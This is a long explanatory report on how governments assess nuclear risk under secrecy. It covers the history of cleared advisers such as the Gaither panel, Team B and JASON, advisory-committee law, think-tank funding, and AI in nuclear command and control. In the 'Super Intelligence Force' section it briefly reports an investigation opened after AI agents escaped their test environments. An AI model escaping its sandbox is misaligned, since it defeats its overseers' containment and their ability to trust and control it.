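A risk estimate also needs a measure of harm. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency maintains the Pentagon's models of nuclear damage. The National Academies found that these models mainly cover immediate effects of military interest, such as blast, cratering and ground shock. Their estimates of harm to people focus on whether troops could still carry out their missions. The models include some collateral harm to people, but not the political, economic and social effects of an attack.

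Military models can miss some kinds of harm, such as injuries from broken glass. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, windows broke over an area nearly 16 times as large as the area of serious structural damage. Cold War planners generally did not regard the resulting injuries as militarily significant, so nobody modeled them well.

The agency told the committee that, apart from electromagnetic pulse, nobody had asked it to fill these gaps, and that it needs a formal requirement before it can work on a model. Military rules require a written estimate of collateral damage before the use of conventional weapons, but the committee found that the equivalent requirement for nuclear weapons was narrower. Secrecy is not the reason for the gaps, so an official with every clearance would still find no complete estimate of the damage in these models.

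### Could there be a better assessment at a higher level?

The committee catalogued the methods that officials chose to describe, and said its catalogue was not exhaustive. It did not estimate the risk of nuclear war or judge how good the government's assessments were. The Department of Defense paid for the study, and the National Academies thank several of the agencies it examined for hosting meetings.

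The committee could also see information only up to the Secret level, and the National Academies acknowledge that critical information might exist at higher levels. Even at the Secret level, the committee did not receive several key documents, including the classified versions of the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Nuclear Posture Review.

A Top Secret estimate of the overall risk may therefore exist. But the committee heard from its likely readers, staff of the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command. It would be odd for officials to ask for broader analysis if they already had it, though anyone who knew of a restricted program could not have mentioned it. An estimate that only a handful of people can read would also be of little use to the officials who write most of the government's nuclear policy.

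The findings describe the government in 2022 and 2023. The committee noted press reports that in February 2022 the White House had formed an emergency task force, or "tiger team," to consider how to respond if Russia used a weapon of mass destruction. The committee thought this effort might grow into a broader ability to analyze the risk.

### War plans that new leaders had to discover

Civilian leaders have sometimes lacked basic facts about their own country's plans. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, studied nuclear command and control around 1960 for the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded largely by the Air Force. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he describes briefing McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's new national security adviser, in January 1961.

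Ellsberg told Bundy that the plans called for essentially the same attack however a war began. American forces would strike every large city in the Soviet Union and China, even if China had no part in the war, and hold nothing in reserve. He also reported that President Eisenhower had secretly given regional commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington or the president was incapacitated. The commander in the Pacific had passed similar authority down to his subordinates. Communications between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day, as did those between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

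Anyone calculating the risk of an unauthorized or mistaken launch would have needed these facts. Eisenhower knew about the delegation because he had ordered it, but Kennedy's national security adviser learned of it from a visiting analyst. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg adds that the military hid a central planning document, the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, from civilian officials, including the Secretary of Defense. The evidence for this is mainly his recollection, although his *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), 1960* shows that he was examining the plan at the time.

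Some military officers also didn't know how many people the plans would kill. In spring 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question for the Joint Chiefs, which the White House sent in Kennedy's name, asking for the number of deaths in the Soviet Union and China. Air Force planners had assured him that nobody had ever calculated this, and he expected the Chiefs to be embarrassed. They answered within about a week that 275 million people would die at once, and 325 million within six months. A second answer added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby.

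The Joint Chiefs produced the estimate promptly when a president asked for it, but the planners Ellsberg worked with did not know it was available. The estimate also left out deaths from fire, which Ellsberg thinks would have doubled the total. He credits this point to the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden, who found that American war planners had omitted fire from their estimates throughout the nuclear era because its effects are harder to predict than those of blast. The Pentagon has since developed some models of how fire spreads, but the National Academies still list fire among the effects that need more study.

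### The warheads Washington did not find

American leaders had a more dangerous gap in their knowledge in October 1962, when they considered invading Cuba to remove Soviet missiles. They knew about the long-range missiles and assumed that the warheads for them had arrived, but didn't know that the Soviet force also had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which it could have used against an invading army.

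The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 of these tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from October 4 to December 1, and American intelligence never located any of them or the bunkers that held them. Analysts mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional type used in coastal defense. Some of the missiles were within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay.

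One clue came on October 25, when American photo analysts spotted a Luna launcher, which could fire either nuclear or conventional rockets. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* includes a memo of November 2 in which General Maxwell Taylor, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" provided that nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if nobody did. If somebody did, Taylor wrote, there was "no experience factor upon which to base an estimate of casualties." He thought the Cubans would have to be "foolhardy" to use such weapons, and he did not know that the warheads were already in Cuba.

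The National Academies quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." Planners seem to have done this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they saw the Soviet launchers but discounted the possibility of nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense at the time, learned of the warheads from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana in 1992.

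It is still uncertain how close the warheads came to being used. Soviet commanders in Cuba needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles, but they could physically fire the tactical weapons without permission. A draft order, much like the authority Eisenhower had delegated, would have let them do so if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow, but the Soviet defense minister never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said commanders received the same instructions orally. On October 27, however, Moscow categorically forbade them to use the weapons without its approval. The National Security Archive concludes that the commanders would very probably have used them against an American landing anyway.

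Secrecy within Washington distorted the lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy had agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, but only a few White House aides knew. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) reports that a Pentagon study written without this knowledge concluded that American power had forced the Soviets to back down. Officials who read the study would have learned that firmness works, but not that the settlement had also depended on a concession.

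### Secrets, mysteries and questions nobody has asked

Intelligence analysts distinguish between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody is hiding, such as the number of warheads in a bunker, and a spy or satellite might discover it. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet, such as what a leader will do in a future crisis. A spy cannot discover the answer because the leader does not know it either. Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, helped popularize the distinction.

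A clearance helps with some parts of a risk estimate and not others. An American clearance gives access to American secrets, but to foreign secrets only if American intelligence has discovered them. The National Academies' findings suggest that there are also questions the government could study but has not.

| Question | Kind | Would an American clearance provide the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How many false warnings did American sensors produce last year? | American secret | Yes, for someone with a need to know |
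| How many tactical warheads were in Cuba in October 1962? | Soviet secret | No, because American intelligence had not found them |
| How would a nuclear war affect the economy and society? | Not fully studied | No, at least not from the Pentagon's damage models |
| Would Soviet commanders in Cuba have fired on an invasion force? | Mystery | No, and the commanders may not have known themselves |
| Would a president launch on an ambiguous warning? | Mystery | No |

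Classified evidence can reduce uncertainty about how leaders would act in a nuclear crisis, though it can't settle the question. Records of past crises show how leaders behaved under pressure, and exercises show how they respond to a simulated warning. But several officials told the National Academies' committee that senior leaders rarely take part in exercises involving nuclear weapons. The government therefore has less evidence than it could have about how leaders would respond, which is one of the most important inputs to an estimate of the risk, and the leaders get less practice.

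### What a clearance does to judgment

Access to secrets can also make officials worse at learning from people who lack it. In late 1968 Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the government, about the effects of getting 15 or 20 special clearances above Top Secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reproduces the warning from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets*.

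Ellsberg said Kissinger would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without the hidden information. After about two weeks, he would start to think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice that the secret reports were often wrong and could mislead him as easily as a newspaper could. In the meantime, he would listen to every outside expert while wondering, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this is so tiring that most people stop listening.

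The story is one man's recollection, published more than 30 years later. *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's generally admiring review of the memoir, cautions that Ellsberg's understanding of his relations with other people is open to question. Ellsberg said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

Officials are right to discount some outside advice. An official who has seen satellite pictures of warheads leaving a storage site should ignore advice that assumes they are still inside. But much outside expertise does not depend on secret information. Eden did not need a current war plan to argue that nuclear explosions start fires and that planners should count the dead. Officials who dismiss people like her for lacking a clearance lose a check on mistakes that everyone inside the system shares.

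### What insiders do know better

Officials with the right access know far more than outsiders about specific and recent facts. They can know how often their own warning systems fail, what their war plans contain and where their weapons are. They may also learn quickly that an adversary has changed its behavior. The National Security Agency reported Soviet nuclear preparations within a month of Able Archer 83, decades before historians could read about them. In the winter of 2021–22, American officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, while many outside specialists doubted it.

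Access to secrets could greatly narrow an official's estimate of the risk and still leave it very uncertain. Suppose an outsider's highest plausible figure for the yearly number of false warnings is 10 times the lowest, and that the same ratio is 5 for the chance that a warning reaches the leader and 50 for the chance that the leader then launches. Multiplying the three figures gives a yearly risk whose highest estimate is 2,500 times the lowest. An official who knew the first two figures exactly would still have a highest estimate 50 times the lowest, such as 1 in 200 compared with 1 in 10,000.

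The National Academies' study was also a limited test of what access to secrets adds. After the classified briefings, the committee reviewed the conclusions it had drawn from public sources and decided that none needed to change. This is encouraging for outside assessors, but the committee was reviewing its own work, and its conclusions were mostly about methods and gaps in research. Secret evidence is unlikely to overturn conclusions of that kind. If the first report had estimated the number of false warnings, the briefings might well have changed that estimate.

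An official's claim to know better is therefore more credible on some questions than on others. Outsiders have good reason to defer to an official who says that a country has moved its warheads, if the official has no obvious motive to mislead. When the same official says that the chance of nuclear war is low, outsiders should ask whether anyone in the government has estimated it and whether the estimate includes accidents.

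## Who advises governments in secret, and who can check the advice?

Officials can all miss the same things, so governments sometimes show secret evidence to people from companies, universities and consultancies and ask for their judgment. These advisers have corrected serious official mistakes and have also made some of their own. People without access to the evidence usually can't tell whether the advisers were right until the advice becomes public, often decades later.

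Governments need private citizens with access to secrets partly because expertise is scarce. During the Second World War, many of the physicists who designed the atomic bomb were professors on leave. Today, most of the people who can train the most capable AI models work for a few companies. Governments also want advice from people with no stake in military budgets, since each armed service tends to stress the threats its own weapons would counter.

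Once cleared, some advisers join a committee, while others work for a research organization under contract, as Daniel Ellsberg did at RAND. Advisers can also serve temporarily as "special government employees," who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep a private job. These employees must report their financial interests and normally stay out of matters that affect those interests, but agencies can waive that restriction. The public may not see the evidence an adviser uses, and most of the financial reports are confidential too.

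### What the law on advisory committees leaves out

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to keep the public informed about the many groups that advise the executive branch. Committees must announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request. Their members must also represent a fair balance of views.

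The law applies to any committee, panel, task force or similar group that Congress, the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains this definition and some of the exceptions. Several of the exceptions matter for advice on nuclear weapons and AI:

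- FACA does not cover a group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.
- It exempts committees that advise the CIA. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt that office's committees for reasons of national security.
- Congress has exempted other bodies by name, including the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the advisory board of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.
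- A committee that the law does cover can still close a meeting, or withhold papers, to protect classified information.
- The law covers groups, so it does not reach one person who advises an official alone. Panels that a contractor assembles usually fall outside it too.

Citizens also have no right to sue under FACA itself. They have to ask a court to order officials to do their legal duty, which is a harder case to win.

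### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In spring 1957, long before the Federal Advisory Committee Act, President Eisenhower asked a panel of private citizens whether the country should spend tens of billions of dollars on fallout shelters. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had chaired the boards of RAND and the Ford Foundation, led the panel until he fell ill. Two businessmen, Robert Sprague and William Foster, took over. Paul Nitze, a former State Department official, wrote much of the report.

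The panel extended its work to all of nuclear strategy and reported in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to use long-range missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion in new spending over five years, roughly what the United States then spent on defense in one year.

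The panel had good evidence that the bombers were vulnerable. RAND analysts had studied the bases for years, and Sprague later recalled an alert exercise in which no bomber took off within the expected warning time. By Sprague's account, General Curtis LeMay, the bomber commander, was not worried, because he expected spy planes to show him the Soviets preparing an attack, and he would then strike first. An outsider could not have learned of this plan from any published document.

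The evidence on Soviet missiles was much weaker. The Soviets had tested a long-range missile in August 1957, but nobody in Washington knew how many they would build. Analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and many readers took this as a forecast of how many they would produce. Secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union gave Eisenhower some reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but by most accounts few members of the panel knew about the flights.

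Eisenhower refused to give the Gaither report to Congress. In December 1957 the *Washington Post* published its main conclusions, so the public read its warnings without seeing the evidence for them. Eisenhower could not fully rebut the warnings without revealing the U-2 spy plane. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. The full report became public only in 1973.

The table shows how estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles for 1961 changed.

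| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | US intelligence agencies jointly | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| Later evidence | Historians | 4, or about 6 with the test range |

Satellite photographs, which began to arrive in August 1960, accounted for most of the fall. The Air Force had overestimated the number 50-fold, and the Army and Navy about 12-fold, although all three had access to much the same intelligence. A large Soviet force would have justified the Air Force's bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Each service's estimate therefore suited its budget interests, though this does not prove that anyone was dishonest.

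The Gaither panel was supposed to be free of such rivalries, and its advice on the bombers was sound. The Air Force kept more of them ready to take off at short notice, as it had already begun planning to do. On missiles, the panel repeated a guess that its members could not check, and their reputations made the guess more persuasive.

### How Oppenheimer lost his access

Advisers who disagree with the government can lose the clearance that makes their advice useful. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear weapons program. At an October 1949 meeting, all eight members present opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, because secret studies suggested that the existing design might not work and because they objected morally to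 a weapon that could kill millions. President Truman went ahead with the program despite their advice.

In July 1953 Oppenheimer published an essay urging more openness about the arms race. The important facts were secret, so he wrote that he had to "reveal its nature without revealing anything." That December the AEC suspended his clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past association with Communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

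At Oppenheimer's security hearing in spring 1954, the AEC's lawyer had a clearance and could confront witnesses with documents from secret files. Oppenheimer's lawyers had none, so they could not read those files and sometimes had to leave the room. The FBI was also listening to his conversations with them. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one in June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

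Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly for his dissent, but he had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviets. Isidor Rabi, who had also opposed the crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee. But after the charge about the hydrogen bomb, every other adviser had reason to think that the government might later treat unwelcome advice as evidence of unreliability.

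Within weeks of J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission published a censored transcript. The Department of Energy released the full text in 2014, and historians found that some of the censored testimony had supported Oppenheimer. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Secretary of Energy voided the decision to revoke his security clearance because the process had been unfair.

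### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics said the CIA had gone from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. They had some evidence, since several estimates in the 1960s had been too low. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board pressed for a competing assessment, and George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, agreed in 1976. Three outside panels received the same secret files as the agency's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, which studied Soviet objectives and included Nitze.

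The outsiders could check every document the CIA relied on, but the organizers chose people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, and nobody set up a third team that took a milder one. This made the exercise a weaker test of official judgment than it could have been. Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It also forecast about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the 235 the Soviets actually had.

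The panel's worst reasoning was about submarines. It had found no sign that the Soviets had a working way to detect American submarines without sound, yet it suggested that they might have deployed one secretly. No amount of access to intelligence could have corrected this estimate, because the panel treated the lack of evidence as support for it. American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002.

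Journalists reported Team B's conclusions in late 1976, but the panel's report became public only in 1992. As a CIA project, Team B was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its requirement for balanced membership. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that in every year from 1974 to 1986 the agency had itself overestimated how fast the Soviets were modernizing their nuclear forces, so Team B had pushed estimates further in the wrong direction.

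Pipes continued to defend the panel, arguing mainly that the CIA had counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. War plans that emerged from Eastern Europe after the Cold War show that the Warsaw Pact was preparing to fight with nuclear weapons, but not that Soviet leaders expected to win.

### JASON and the aging bombs

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. Its members choose new members, keep their university jobs and spend several weeks together each summer on questions from government agencies. They work under contract, now through the nonprofit MITRE.

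One of JASON's most useful studies concerned the plutonium cores, or "pits," of American nuclear weapons. Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays, and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so it could not explode an old one to see whether it still worked. Officials had estimated that pits might last 45 to 60 years and were considering a large factory to replace them. The weapons laboratories measured old plutonium and studied samples made to age faster. JASON reviewed this classified work in 2006 and found that most types of pit would last at least a century.

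The government published a short summary, so outsiders could read the conclusion and the general reasoning, but not the weapon data. In 2012 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reported no unexpected aging in plutonium aged to the equivalent of 150 years. But in 2019 JASON complained that research on aging had received too little priority, and urged the government to resume making pits as soon as it could.

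This review worked because its question had a physical answer and experiments could show that the advisers were wrong. JASON's members also did not make pits themselves, and the scientists whose work they checked could correct JASON's mistakes. Team B worked under none of these conditions.

JASON has had failures too. In 1966 its members helped design a barrier of electronic sensors that did not stop North Vietnamese troops and supplies from moving south, as intended. Around the same time, four members examined whether tactical nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would do little against scattered guerrillas, and that American bases would be excellent targets if the other side obtained them. The study became public in 2003, so outsiders could not cite or criticize it for 36 years.

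JASON's independence also depends on agencies that can stop funding it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency ended its sponsorship after JASON refused to accept members the agency had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped its main contract with JASON, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons took over as sponsor. JASON survived both times because another office wanted its advice.

### The AI commission and the lawsuit that opened it

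In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the President. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, the other members included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, and senior managers from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These executives knew the technology well, but their companies sold, or hoped to sell, cloud computing and AI to the government.

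The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence received more than 100 briefings in its first year or so and opened none of its meetings to the public. A commentator quoted in Lawfare complained that the public knew only that the members had met. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2019 under both the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act, and won a ruling under the latter that December.

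The government then argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be an advisory committee, and that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, whom FACA would exclude. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected both arguments in June 2020. Congress had made the members' posts temporary, and the same law exempted another commission from FACA but not this one. Because the ruling depended on the law's wording, Congress can keep a future AI commission closed by adding a sentence that exempts it from FACA.

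EPIC eventually obtained thousands of pages. They included papers from closed working groups, an intelligence research agency's presentation on AI and threats, and emails, with names blacked out, in which staff discussed their criticism of European privacy law. They also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission, without public disclosure at the time. It found no indication that he had broken ethics rules.

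The records did not reveal a mistake as serious as the missile gap. The commission mostly recommended policies rather than estimating a risk, so nobody can check its accuracy as they can with the missile forecasts. It called for much more federal spending on AI research, which could have benefited the members' companies but may also have been good advice. The commission's work was more than half over before the lawsuit let outsiders watch it reach its final recommendations, which it approved in public in March 2021.

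### Executives in uniform and officials on boards

Some technology executives now advise from inside the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army made four of them lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the military software company Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. The Army said it would keep them away from business that involved their employers. Three days after they were sworn in, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing is not evidence of a favor, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover what a reserve officer tells a commander in private, so outsiders have to trust the Army to keep the two roles separate.

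Former government officials also take roles at AI companies. Paul Nakasone, who directed the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In 2025 Anthropic formed a national security advisory council whose members included two former heads of the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Former officials can tell a company which dangers deserve attention, and may notice security weaknesses that its engineers would miss.

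Former officials must still protect the secrets they learned in office. If a former intelligence chief says that a company's safeguards are adequate, the public can't tell whether that judgment reflects secret knowledge of the threats, the company's own account or loyalty to its board. The former chief may be unable to explain the basis for it, even when the explanation would be reassuring.

### The Super Intelligence Force

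On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force." *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists its leaders as Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

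Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no budget or legal authority. Stan also notes a possible conflict, because Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, after AI agents escaped their test environments. The task force is supposed to coordinate with AI companies, including the two under investigation. This could make the companies more forthcoming or more careful about what they admit.

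The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and that Michael is to build a system to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

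All the task force members named so far are federal officials. If that remains true, FACA does not apply and the public has no right to attend meetings. FOIA may not help much either, because according to the 2020 ruling on the AI commission, it covers White House units only if they have substantial independent authority. A task force that coordinates on the President's behalf may have none. Requests to the members' own agencies might produce more records.

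Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability."

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the council's first 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the investor Marc Andreessen and Catz, who had served on the earlier AI commission. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher, the physicist John Martinis. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) called this an apparent "striking departure" from earlier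 councils, though the White House said it would appoint more members.

Meta, Nvidia and Google also signed Trump's voluntary safety accord in September, so the council has members with large stakes in companies whose "accountability" it will assess. But its private members bring it under FACA, so outsiders should be able to attend its open meetings and read its papers, except for classified or otherwise exempt material.

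Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that he compared this to the way banks and their regulators developed models of financial risk together. But bank regulators can legally demand a bank's records. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary program for supervising large investment banks, and its chairman said that "voluntary regulation does not work." Clayton, who later chaired the same commission, also argues that falling behind rivals is a serious risk.

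### Who pays the people who might object

Researchers at think tanks could in principle challenge secret advice, since they study the same subjects and can publish, but many depend on money from organizations with an interest in nuclear weapons. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examined this dependence at 45 think tanks. The sample came from the 40 highest-ranked think tanks in each of two categories, foreign policy and defense, in a 2017 index, after removing overlaps and eight institutions that lacked data or did not fit.

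They then looked for donations from companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons and from governments whose security policy relies on nuclear deterrence. They found company money at 58 percent of the think tanks, government money at 91 percent and both at 56 percent. The article says that every think tank took money from at least one of the two groups, but these percentages account for only about 42 of the 45, a small discrepancy that does not change the main finding. In 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the top-ranked defense think tank, listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies.

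To learn whether the money mattered, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One analyst said a funder's pressure had ended a research project. A grant manager at a weapons company hoped recipients would "think twice" before contradicting its interests.

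Egeland and Pelopidas think direct censorship is rare. In their view, funders have more influence by choosing whom to support, since even a sincere analyst may have a job only because a donor likes their views. They cite historical research finding that NATO administrators agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. People who later estimated the harm of a nuclear war had less research to work with.

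These findings have limits. Thirteen interviewees, some recruited through others, can show how influence works but not how common it is. The definition of an interested government includes every NATO member, so even a modest grant from Denmark's foreign ministry counts as funding from one. The survey could not show whether donations reached the people who worked on nuclear weapons, and it did not cover money from supporters of disarmament, which is comparatively tiny according to the article.

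Think tanks reply that they do not depend on any single donor. One of the analysts agreed that having several funders gave researchers more freedom, though another said that trying to satisfy them all produced bland consensus. An interviewee with more than 15 years in leadership said their organization had largely kept its integrity and probably lost donors as a result. Other researchers, writing in Responsible Statecraft (2021), traced millions of dollars to major think tanks but acknowledged that they did not know how the money had influenced the work.

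Independent funding for nuclear risk research has also become scarcer. The MacArthur and Hewlett foundations have left the field because they saw too little progress toward their policy goals, according to the Wilson Center. Researchers therefore depend more on governments and contractors, even if none of those funders asks for a particular conclusion.

### Checking advice without publishing the secrets

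Private advisers have sometimes known better than the officials they advised. The Gaither panel was right to worry that bombers were vulnerable on the ground, and JASON gave the government a sound reason not to rush into replacing thousands of plutonium pits. Banning people with industry ties would exclude many of those who understand frontier AI best. But the missile gap and Team B show that intelligent people with clearances can be badly wrong, and that secrecy can protect their errors from criticism for years.

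Some protections can work without revealing secrets. A government can publish advisers' names and financial interests and choose reviewers who disagree. If the CIA had added a third team with a milder view of the Soviet Union in 1976, its members could have challenged the bomber forecast and the reasoning about submarines while every document stayed classified. Advisers can also publish a summary that separates measurements from guesses, as the National Academies committee on nuclear risk partly did.

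The government owned the plutonium measurements that JASON reviewed, and could give another team the same data. With AI, companies own most of the evidence about their unreleased models, and agreements with outside testers may limit what those testers can report. An adviser from an AI company may therefore know more than the officials who ask for advice, and those officials may have no other way to check what the adviser tells them. When the President's council reports on model control, readers will need to know which findings rest on tests that someone outside the companies could repeat.

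## What can outsiders find out about AI in nuclear command and control?

Outsiders can find out that the United States uses older forms of AI in its missile warning system and that its nuclear commanders want to use more AI. They can't find out which newer models, if any, the command system contains, how often those models fail, or what a crew does when the software contradicts a radar. They know even less about the other nuclear states. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on President Biden's National Security Council, says that how countries are bringing AI into their militaries is "obviously a well-kept secret."

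The word "AI" also makes outside assessment harder because it covers very different software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of an unclassified workshop for 30 specialists and officials, distinguishes three types: rule-based AI, which follows instructions that programmers wrote; machine learning, which finds patterns in training data; and generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces new text or images. A commander who tells Congress about AI may mean any of these, and they fail in different ways. Engineers can search a rule-based program for the faulty rule, but a large trained model has no such list of rules.

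### The American evidence, from strongest to weakest

Internal documents released under FOIA are the best evidence because officials wrote them to instruct colleagues, not to impress outsiders. But they tend to be old. The most useful one on the reliability of nuclear command dates from 2020 and does not cover AI.

Budgets and contracts are hard to fake, but they describe the work only briefly. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that modernizing nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years. The Air Force had already awarded a $13 billion contract for new airborne command posts. Neither figure shows how much of the money will pay for AI. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build AI agents that help plan military operations, starting with the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The contract shows that the Pentagon is bringing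 AI into military planning, but not whether that includes planning for nuclear war.

Commanders' statements are more direct but vaguer. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that he saw opportunities to bring it "into the nuclear systems architecture." A year later his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the House that AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission." *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this as a sign of how fast AI is being adopted.

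The change from the future to the present tense is informative, but "mission" is a broad word. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* list six responsibilities for the command, including operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, such as jamming. The software Correll had in mind may have little to do with launching nuclear weapons. He is also an advocate of military AI, and GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports his view that the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly for military tasks will have "a profound, possibly existential advantage."

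Pledges are weaker evidence of what a government has built than of what it is willing to promise. Outsiders have to infer the rest, partly from what specialists tell them. Specialists at the 2025 workshop said that rule-based AI already combines data from several command centers for early warning. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, though much of the command system was too old to run modern AI. They did not know whether it was considering generative AI.

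Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI could shape how leaders read a nuclear warning, because militaries already use it for intelligence analysis and decision support in conventional wars. Her inference is plausible, since a president in a crisis would rely on many of the same intelligence agencies, but it does not establish that any particular warning or launch system contains a trained model.

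| Function | What outsiders can establish for the United States | Best evidence | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Rule-based software combines data from several command centers | Specialists' accounts | Error rates; whether trained models help to identify launches |
| Planning | Regional commands have begun to try AI planning tools | Contracts | Whether AI selects or ranks nuclear targets |
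| Communications | Work is under way on AI to protect command networks from hackers | Specialists' accounts | Which networks it protects, and what it may do without approval |
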